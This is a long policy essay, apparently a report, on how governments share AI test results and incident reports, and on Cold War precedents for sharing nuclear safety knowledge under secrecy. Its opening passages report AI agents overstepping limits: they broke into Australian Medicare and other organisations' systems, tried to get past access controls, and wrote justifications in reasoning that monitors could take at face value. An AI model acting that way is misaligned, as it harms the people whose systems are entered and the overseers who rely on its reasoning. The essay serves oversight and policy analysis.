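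This matters for anyone who monitors AI agents by reading their reasoning. A monitor that sees "these people are simulated" might let the agent continue, which would have been wrong in the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers have an incentive to dismiss such results ("it knew it was only a test"), and the study gives outside testers a good answer.

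It also bears on the Australian case, although OpenAI's model was looking for health statistics there, not trying to win a hacking exercise. If OpenAI released its logs, researchers could check whether that model had also written a poor justification for accessing systems it should not have. Without the logs, other governments know what the agent took from Medicare but little about the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

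AISI published this material, so it did not need an alliance to spread it, and an official in Kenya could read it as soon as one in Canberra. The NCSC may have privately told its Five Eyes partners more, such as the targets' identities, but there is no report that it did. Australia's cyber agency has since published a guidance page on the same subject, *Securing AI testing environments*.

AISI might suffer for this kind of openness, since it named two companies that it depends on for access. However, the American restrictions better explain why it didn't get access to Anthropic's next Mythos model.

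### Must anyone tell a foreign government now?

Several new rules and promises followed the summer's incidents. A country in Australia's position would want to check whether they include a duty to tell a government when an agent has entered its systems.

| Measure | Who reports to whom | Must anyone tell an affected foreign government? |
|---|---|---|
| US AI task force's requirement, 9 October | Developers, presumably to US authorities | No such duty announced |
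| Reporting law under consideration in Australia | Developers to the Australian government | It could require foreign developers to tell Australia |
| OpenAI's disclosure promises | OpenAI to affected organisations | Only by the company's own choice |
| US–China incident channel, September | The two governments to each other | No public sign of one, and no role for third countries |

The American requirement that developers report security incidents came three days after Kwon's hearing. It fills a gap, but the announcement, as reported, does not extend it to foreign victims. If the Medicare breach happened again, the US government might now learn of it within days, but the Australian government would hear only if OpenAI kept its promises or American officials decided to tell it.

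That could leave an ally in a more uncomfortable position than before, because a US agency would know about a breach of the ally's systems while the ally did not. American officials would have good reason to tell the ally quickly, since they would want the same in return. But they might want to wait if, for example, American systems had the same flaw and engineers had not yet fixed it. The White House gave a similar reason for holding new models back from British testers.

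Australia's own proposals would help it more. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome a reporting regime. Companies often support a law before it is drafted, so their support will mean more if it continues once the deadlines and fines are known.

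The deadlines would matter less than one might expect. If Australia had copied the five-day limit that the EU's code of practice sets for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, counting from 12 August. That is 24 days earlier than it did, but still 60 days after the breach. A deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't require the company to look for incidents. Australia would also need to require monitoring, and it would be hard to inspect monitoring done in California.

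OpenAI has changed its monitoring. It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now serves its models stored copies of web pages. It also says its current systems would have detected the Australian activity and called in staff for an urgent review. If that is true, these changes do more for foreign governments than any of the reporting rules, because they make a breach less likely and address the 55 days.

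OpenAI promised a disclosure framework in September, when it confirmed the German wiki incident, and Kwon described part of it at the hearing. According to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026), the company will notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and it is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. Kwon also said it would use "all the right channels", so that notice of an incident reaches several parts of a government instead of a single inbox.

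These are sensible promises, but OpenAI decides when they apply. It judged that the visit to the health and welfare institute fell below its threshold for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". But its agents had also tried to get past the institute's access controls. Most governments would probably want to know about a failed break-in, and OpenAI did not explain in its apology where the threshold lies.

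By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. It has not published the full list, so outsiders can't tell how many were foreign governments or how long each waited to be told. Anthropic, whose agents compromised at least three organisations, had not named them either. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said at the hearing that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and that it would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

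The most surprising of the new arrangements is a channel for AI incidents between two rivals, the United States and China. Axios reported the U.S. announcement in September, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments have released few details, and there is no sign that either must use the channel when a company's agents break into the other's systems.

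No comparable channel between the United States and Australia is public, perhaps because allies don't seem to need one. An American official can already warn Australia by calling a Five Eyes counterpart, but has far fewer people to call to warn China. These contacts help only if someone who has the information also has a reason to pass it on. In August 2026 the information was with OpenAI's security team, which belonged to no alliance, and a channel between the two governments would not have reached it.

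## Classified tests of AI models for weapons knowledge

When governments test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the testers often need secret information and can create more of it. Secrecy therefore matters much more in these tests than it did in the Medicare case, where no secrecy law is known to have stopped OpenAI from telling Australia about the breach.

In a test on nerve agents, for example, the questions show which steps experts consider difficult, and the correct answers amount to parts of a recipe. The result can be sensitive too, since an attacker could use it to choose which model to steal or misuse. In a hacking test, the record may contain a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

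Grading can also leak secrets. If a model suggests four temperatures for a reaction and the examiner marks the third as correct, anyone who sees the marked answers learns the temperature. Giving only a total score is much safer. The answer key to 100 questions with four options each contains 200 bits (one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer), while a single score from 0 to 100 contains at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. But a developer that could resubmit its answers with one changed each time would see the score rise whenever the new answer was right, and could slowly reconstruct the key. Agencies therefore have a reason to limit both the number of scores they give out and the detail in each.

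### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. All of it is secret unless the government has declassified it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Most other American secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. Officials normally set those to expire within 25 years, but Restricted Data has no expiry date.

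The government has declassified most of the nuclear information that a power station needs, but non-specialists find it hard to tell what is still secret. The Department of Energy publishes a guide to recognising secret nuclear information, which covers subjects such as improvised devices, weapon locations and foreign nuclear programmes.

It is unclear how far the law applies to private work. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

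If an AI model combined published physics papers and correctly worked out a feature of a warhead, its answer might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared. A company that tests its own model for such knowledge normally can't learn from the government which answers are right, and a correct answer could put secrets on servers that aren't authorised to hold them.

### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

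The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, can avoid this problem by testing models in its own secure setting. In April 2024, its staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it misbehave. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

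Bringing the model to the experts meant that they could draw on what they knew without sending secret questions to a company. After a year of this work, the two sides began to build a filter for Claude's ordinary users. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process, which went roughly as follows:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.
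2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts helped both sides, because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

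In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. Since every wrong label was a missed weapons prompt, weapons prompts must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8% divided by 5.2%). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the 3/*n* rule that applied to the drone trials, finding no false alarms in 80 prompts shows only that the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 4%.

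That limit is loose for a system that screens real conversations, because dangerous ones are rare. If the classifier screened a million harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones and nine or ten dangerous ones.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately concerning, so they may have been easier to catch than a careful attacker's.

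The classifier judges a conversation's topic and the user's apparent intent, not whether Claude's answer is correct, so Anthropic can run it without knowing any weapon secrets. But Anthropic's account contains no findings from the year of red-teaming. A foreign government can learn from it how well the classifier performed in one test, but not how much information about bombs the model contained.

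Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters in partnership with NNSA. It did not publish NNSA's list of warning signs. A foreign developer could copy the procedure but would need a nuclear agency willing to supply the signs. A French company might get them from French weapons experts, but Singapore has no such experts.

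### The taskforce and the move to classified testing

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. According to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, the memorandum made the Energy Department, working through the National Nuclear Security Administration, responsible for testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. It also told the US AI Safety Institute to test at least two models for other dangers, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons.

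A month later, the institute announced an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Pentagon, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together. A joint taskforce made sense because no single agency employs experts on warheads, viruses and power grids.

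By May 2026 the taskforce, led by CAISI, had participants from more than ten agencies. Its legal basis changed in June, when President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not mention the taskforce. The agencies may well have kept working together, since they don't need a presidential memorandum to do so.

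CAISI had meanwhile expanded its testing. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May to let CAISI test their models in classified environments before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with the centre. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. Officials from other agencies could join the evaluations through TRAINS. It is not clear how many of these evaluations involved classified material.

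The June executive order that allowed officials up to 30 days with a new model also gave the NSA a central role in cyber testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order contains no provision for sharing them with allies.

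The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

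ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In June the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent director and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the AP that its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

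AISI works with GCHQ's NCSC, so some of its testing is very likely secret. But AISI publishes detailed results on American models' hacking abilities, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

### What an ally could receive

If American testers find that a new model gives useful help with a weapon and Britain asks about it, the answer depends on how much of the test Britain wants to see. The examples and routes below are illustrative, because officials would decide each case separately.

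| Part of the test | Example | Route for a chemical, biological or cyber test | Extra step if the weapon is nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | "The model gives a beginner meaningful help" | Public statement, or release to named countries | Check that it reveals no Restricted Data |
| Score | 67% of answers correct | Release to named countries, plus the developer's consent if the score is confidential | The same check |
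| Method | How testers wrote prompts and graded answers | Publication of the general parts and release of sensitive ones to named countries, perhaps with an export licence | A nuclear agreement for any part that reveals weapon data |
| Questions and answers | A production step and the correct temperature | Release of a secret document to named countries, with originator control | A nuclear agreement that covers the information |

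The Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement for cooperation before the United States can share Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapon design information, with a foreign government. The UK–US nuclear agreement meets this requirement and covers weapon design. Membership of the Five Eyes or AUKUS is not enough, nor is a REL TO marking, which lists the countries allowed to receive a document. American officials have much more freedom to decide what to share with which allies about chemical, biological and cyber tests.

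They may still choose to send nothing. The only passage on allies in the 2026 memorandum directs the Secretary of State to plan how to share findings about threatening foreign AI. An ally may therefore find it easier to get an American assessment of a Chinese model than of an American one. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 fits this pattern, although the two institutes also tested American models together in 2024.

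### Signs of fragmentation

The evidence of duplication is indirect, because no government appears to have published a count of the secret tests that its allies have already run. NNSA, CAISI, the NSA, AISI and the developers all have reasons to test models for dangerous knowledge. Some repetition is useful, as AISI's disagreement with OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra showed, but a team that spends weeks building a test an ally already has is wasting effort.

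In the June memorandum, the White House gave the NSA and the intelligence agencies 120 days, or until about 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The agencies seem to have been using different methods, since otherwise the order would hardly have been necessary. They must write the standard methods "at appropriate classification levels", so foreign testers may see only part of them.

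There is better evidence that outsiders cannot compare the results. In the Network's 2024 pilot, the institutes had to exchange code and logs to explain why their maths scores differed. Teams that cannot show each other their classified logs have no way to explain such differences. Secret thresholds also make comparison harder. For example, nobody outside the review can tell where Mythos 5.1 falls on the NSA's benchmark.

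Researchers without a clearance can't check the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The agency might label ordinary models as dangerous if the benchmark were too easy, or let a dangerous one escape review if it were too hard, and the public wouldn't see the scores needed to question the result.

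Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know the framework's thresholds, which models it covered or which "trusted partners" had early access. A small developer that wanted to cooperate would have trouble telling whether the framework applied to it.

### What secrecy protects

There is a strong case for secrecy, at least for nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts can test a model against real design knowledge only in a secure setting, and the filter on Claude came out of such work. Without secrecy they would probably not have run these tests, and the public would have had to rely on people who did not know the right answers.

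Secrecy also keeps tests valid, because models can learn questions that circulate widely. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this point to FedScoop. His company builds AI tests and would benefit if governments wanted private ones, but the problem is real. A public threshold has a similar weakness, since a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy about the cyber benchmark may be unavoidable.

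These arguments justify hiding the questions, the answers and perhaps the exact threshold. They do little to justify hiding how a company becomes a trusted partner, or whether the agencies have tested a model that anyone can already buy. Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

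### Ways to share without the secrets

One remedy is to publish a test's results but keep its questions private. Scale did this on 28 October 2026 with DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI under a research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions about work that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%.

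The most useful finding is that the models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. They also refused no more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to. An AISI tester can learn from this that recognising a danger is a poor predictor of refusal, and can check this with other questions. CAISI had stopped publishing its own research by then, so foreign testers got this information from its private partner instead.

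In July, NIST launched a platform that takes a related approach. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models in selected areas on data that nobody else has. If NIST allowed it, an ally could in principle submit a model for grading without seeing the data, though the ally would still have to trust NIST's questions.

Harmless stand-in questions are easier to share. The artificial prompts in the NNSA project let Anthropic check its filter without seeing the agency's secrets. DualChem's ambiguous questions are also a kind of stand-in for openly harmful requests. But a model might do well on stand-ins and badly on the secret questions, or the reverse. Testers could measure this by running both sets on, say, ten models in a secure room and publishing only how closely the two rankings of the models agreed. An institute with no access to the secret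 set would then know how far to trust the harmless one.

Officials could also write a separate, less secret document for an ally's civilian institute that cannot open the full report. NNSA took a similar approach with its list of warning signs. The agency kept its knowledge of weapons classified and wrote a separate document that was useful at a lower level of secrecy.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could check tests that the public cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory review the NSA's standard. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff. They depend on the Pentagon for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. This review is still a proposal. The closest existing practice is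 the taskforce's use of national laboratories, such as PNNL (2024) in Washington state, but these laboratories help run the tests rather than review them from outside.

A reviewer could also come from an ally. A British specialist with the right clearance might sit with the American testers, look at the questions and logs, and tell AISI only whether the main finding was sound. AISI would learn less than from running its own test, but much more than from an American assurance that the model had passed.

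## How nuclear weapon safety knowledge was shared under secrecy

In the 1970s, American nuclear experts commented on French weapons ideas without handing over their own designs. A cleared ally who learned only whether an American AI test was sound would be in much the same position as France was. The United States gave Britain its designs, and it told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, about a lock against unauthorised use. Governments have since declassified many of the papers on these exchanges, so outsiders can see much more of them than of most secret AI tests.

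### Locks and safe designs

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. It guards against thieves and disobedient officers. If the code has four digits and the PAL disables the weapon after ten wrong tries, a thief who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the lock.

A lock does little to prevent an accidental explosion if an aircraft carrying a bomb crashes and burns. Modern weapons surround a core of plutonium or uranium with ordinary explosive, which must go off at several points almost at once to squeeze the core evenly. A fire or a bullet would normally set it off at only one point. American designers aim for "one-point safety", meaning that a detonation at one point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT. The ordinary explosive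 can still scatter plutonium, as it did near Palomares, Spain, in 1966.

An official can briefly describe a lock without revealing anything about the bomb it secures. But one-point safety depends on the shape of the core and the placement of the explosive, so a designer who wants detailed help with it has to reveal much of the bomb's design.

American law makes a similar distinction. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2164*, the president may authorise civil cooperation that shares Restricted Data, the "born secret" nuclear category, on health and safety, but not on weapon design. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that nuclear information outside that category needs no cooperation agreement. The United States could therefore share the idea of a weapon lock much more easily than the design of a safe weapon.

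### Britain and the 1958 agreement

Congress loosened the law in 1958 for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, which then meant only Britain. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and their laboratories have exchanged secret design information under it since. In 2024 they removed the need to renew parts of it every few years. The political scientist Richard Ullman wrote in 1989 that the two countries "routinely exchanged" weapon designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*.

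This access makes detailed safety warnings possible. If American tests showed that an explosive was likely to go off when dropped, British designers could check the drawings to see whether their own warheads used it in the same way, which they couldn't tell from the warning alone.

Britain did not always use what it learned through this access. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock, without a code, until it retired the last bombs in 1998. British commanders had known about American coded locks for decades but preferred to rely on trusted officers.

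### Indirect guidance to France

France had a much narrower agreement, which from 1961 let it receive some classified information on training, planning and the operation of delivery systems. The United States suspended the agreement in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle pulled French forces out of NATO's military command. President Richard Nixon later revived cooperation.

Safety was one of the first subjects the United States and France took up. In November 1971, Secretary of State William Rogers cabled the Paris embassy the text of a letter setting out which safety procedures and systems the two sides could discuss. According to the archive's summary of the cable (Rogers, 1971, in *Military Relations with France*), the Americans could not exchange Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that covers the military use of nuclear weapons.

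Six months later the rule sounded a little looser, when Handyside (1972), in *Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks with the French*, told a British diplomat that the talks would include no Restricted Data that France did not already have. Even under that standard, an American who repeated a secret the French had worked out for themselves would confirm that they had got it right.

The best-known technique, "negative guidance", had the same weakness. French experts described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them if they were on the wrong track. The Americans handed over no drawings, but their comments could still reveal a lot. If the French were considering eight approaches and only one would work, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify it.

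American officials understood that even a short answer could give an ally useful weapons information. In 1975 the Pentagon held samples of French materials and parts for missile re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. It wanted to expose them to radiation in an underground nuclear test without telling France. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Cooperation with France*, warned that "a simple confirmation" was all the French needed, so an overenthusiastic Pentagon official could easily pass on the result. The tests concerned missile performance rather than safety, but a one-word answer about a safety design could be just as useful.

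The legality of this cooperation is still disputed. In 1989 the White House and the State Department said it was "entirely consistent" with the Atomic Energy Act, while Ullman argued that it had almost certainly broken American law. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear analyst, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Washington may have violated the spirit of the law on some issues, and at times perhaps the letter. A 1985 amendment allowed the two countries to exchange certain classified information on safety, security and reliability, and they updated it in 1996.

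Washington also used the programme as leverage. Nixon told President Georges Pompidou in 1973 that American help came with no political conditions. But the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, a collection of official records, describes a Pentagon plan in March 1974 to freeze or slow both missile and safety cooperation after a dispute with France over energy policy. A Pentagon officer noted that French politicians did not consider the safety work very valuable, so withholding it probably put little pressure on them. The next year Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, wanted to "dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage".

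Handyside's *Guidance on Nuclear Weapons Safety Talks with French*, a cable from June 1972, shows that American officials planned to keep Britain generally informed about the talks without telling France. According to Tertrais, they had apparently promised France not to do this. An ally that discovered such an arrangement would have good reason to share less in later talks.

### The Soviet Union, Russia and China

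The United States invented permissive action links (PALs) while it feared that a Soviet accident or a rogue Soviet officer could start a nuclear war. In the early 1960s it shared the basic idea with Moscow, partly through a public speech by a Pentagon official in December 1962. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, and both sides could see the benefit.

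The United States and Russia cooperated on actual warheads only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 they agreed to exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security, and scientists from their weapons laboratories worked together for years. Some exchanges of information have continued when relations were much worse. Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine, according to *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024).

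The United States shared less with China. When China asked for help with PALs in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared giving away too much weapons technology. By then these locks were far more sophisticated and built more deeply into the weapon, so a useful explanation would have revealed more than one did in 1962.

The United States and China cooperated on civilian nuclear safety and on guarding nuclear material. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes a Chinese delegation's visit to Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, in April 1979. The tour covered reactor safety and safeguards for nuclear materials. During a similar visit that June, the hosts kept the guests away from classified information and sensitive facilities.

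Contact between weapons scientists can reveal secrets in both directions. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, gave a talk at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1980. When a Chinese physicist invited him to return, Agnew accepted on condition that he could see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He became the first Westerner to visit it and walked through its tunnels. American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried shock waves from explosions, so Agnew took home rock samples with his hosts' permission.

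Hecker, who also used to run Los Alamos, says cooperation helped China build a modern nuclear regulator and protect its nuclear materials better. He was closely involved in this work and may be inclined to value it highly. He also stresses that China could innovate on its own, so it might have made some of these improvements without American help. Still, it seems unlikely that protecting Chinese plutonium better made Americans less safe.

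The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says strategic competition has since "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security. Experts met unofficially at the centre in July 2026, two months before the governments announced their channel for AI incidents.

### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenges the assumption that governments share safety knowledge with friends and withhold it from enemies. He studies American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety knowledge with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia and China mainly in the 1990s, and Pakistan around the turn of the century.

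Ding argues that how easily safety knowledge can be shared depends heavily on the complexity of the technology. A government can describe a simple safety method in general terms, and a competent foreign engineer can work out the rest. Complex methods depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and struggle to write down. To pass it on, specialists need long contact with each other and have to discuss real weapons, which may expose secrets, so they need to build trust first.

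The theory explains why the United States could help the Soviet Union, an enemy, in 1962 but refused to help a less hostile China three decades later. It also fits Russia, whose weapons scientists had time to build relationships with their American counterparts. The United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but is not known to have supplied PALs. Pakistani officials also had reason to be cautious, because a foreign lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

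These are only four cases, and they differed in more than complexity. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and Americans feared that thieves would steal its weapons. In the same decade, Washington suspected China of spying on American laboratories. Complexity probably does more to explain how a government can share a safety method than whether it will want to.

France, which is not one of Ding's cases, suggests that partial sharing is possible. Although the technology was complex, regular meetings and comments on French work conveyed some of the knowledge. However, the legality of this help was in doubt, and France had to ask the right questions.

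### Where the comparison with AI holds

Bucknall and colleagues use nuclear cooperation as a precedent in their study of AI safety work between rivals. They consider four risks: that joint work makes AI more capable in general, that it helps the rival catch up, that it exposes other secrets, and that it gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in). They then apply these risks to four kinds of work:

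| Kind of work | Example | A risk if a rival takes part | Overall difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about the data centre's weaknesses | Lower |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what developers should report after an incident | A country bends the standard to its own advantage | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for research | The rival uses it to build harmful systems | Higher |
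| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability together | The rival learns how to get more out of its own models | Higher |

The ranking fits the nuclear record fairly well. An agreed protocol resembles the idea of a lock, because people can write it down without opening up their systems. Verification has a precedent in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. But Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, and they do not argue that rivals should avoid the harder kinds of work. A joint hacking test might be more useful than a protocol that rivals sign but do not follow.

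Ding's distinction also applies to AI. The advice to cut agents off from the internet before testing their hacking skills is like the idea of a weapon lock, because any institute could adopt it after reading AISI's report on its July accident. The American, British and Singaporean institutes needed close contact to explain their different maths scores, and rivals would find such contact much harder to arrange.

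Safety work can also improve performance, in both nuclear weapons and AI. The stated aims of Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, the 1975 order that widened the French talks, were to make underground tests safer and persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere. But the order also allowed the Americans to share technology that would "improve the efficacy" of French underground tests. Training a chatbot on human feedback similarly improves both safety and performance. If the American government had refused to share safety knowledge that could also improve performance, it would have had little to offer France, and the same policy would leave it with little to offer on AI.

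Shoker and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI, propose a direct successor to Cold War data exchanges. Governments would share the results of evaluations and red-teaming of military AI, beginning with the countries that signed an American declaration on responsible military use. They could also run joint exercises in which each side watches a model in a controlled setting. If they came to trust each other, they could also exchange the prompts.

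They argue that results show what a model can do with less risk of revealing how its makers built it. That holds for many general-purpose models, but a weapon's faults are often the most sensitive information about it. If testers found that a targeting system overlooked trucks under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who learned of the result could hide trucks from the system without knowing how it was built.

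They also expect disclosure to calm crises. If a government had already admitted that its drones sometimes misread a border, its rival would be more likely to believe that a later crossing was an accident. A government planning a deliberate crossing could exploit this by admitting to a fault in advance, so the rival would want a way to check the claim. China responded to the American declaration with its own initiative, so the exchange would probably start without the rival that worries Washington most.

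### Where the comparison fails

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and controlled the laboratories that designed them, so Kissinger could slow the French programme by giving the Pentagon an order. A White House official can also hold back a company's AI model, as AISI found in September 2026, but officials cannot share what companies have not told them. Shoker and colleagues therefore want AI companies to take part in the exchanges themselves.

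Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The Americans and French first agreed on the limits of their safety talks in 1971 and signed the amendment that gave those talks a firmer legal basis in 1985. Late advice can still be useful for warheads, which stay in service for decades, but AI models can be replaced much sooner. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the US government blocked foreigners from using its predecessor. A test result that took even one year to be cleared for sharing might describe a model that few people still used, though the test method could remain useful for longer.

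The biggest difference is probably that AI models are software. A thief who steals a locked bomb still has to defeat the lock, but someone who copies a model's files can retrain it to stop refusing requests and avoid any filter that runs on the developer's servers. Shoker and colleagues think export controls on computer hardware can limit the spread of language models but not stop it.

Copying also helps safety. A laboratory in Nairobi can download AISI's testing software for free and use it without years of meetings or a security clearance, whereas no government could have distributed knowledge of one-point safety that way.

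Shoker and colleagues add that governments will join such exchanges only if they agree on what the risks are. In 1962, the US and Soviet governments both knew that an accidental nuclear explosion would be a disaster. With AI, it is unclear even under the EU's reporting rules whether the German wiki episode was a serious incident.
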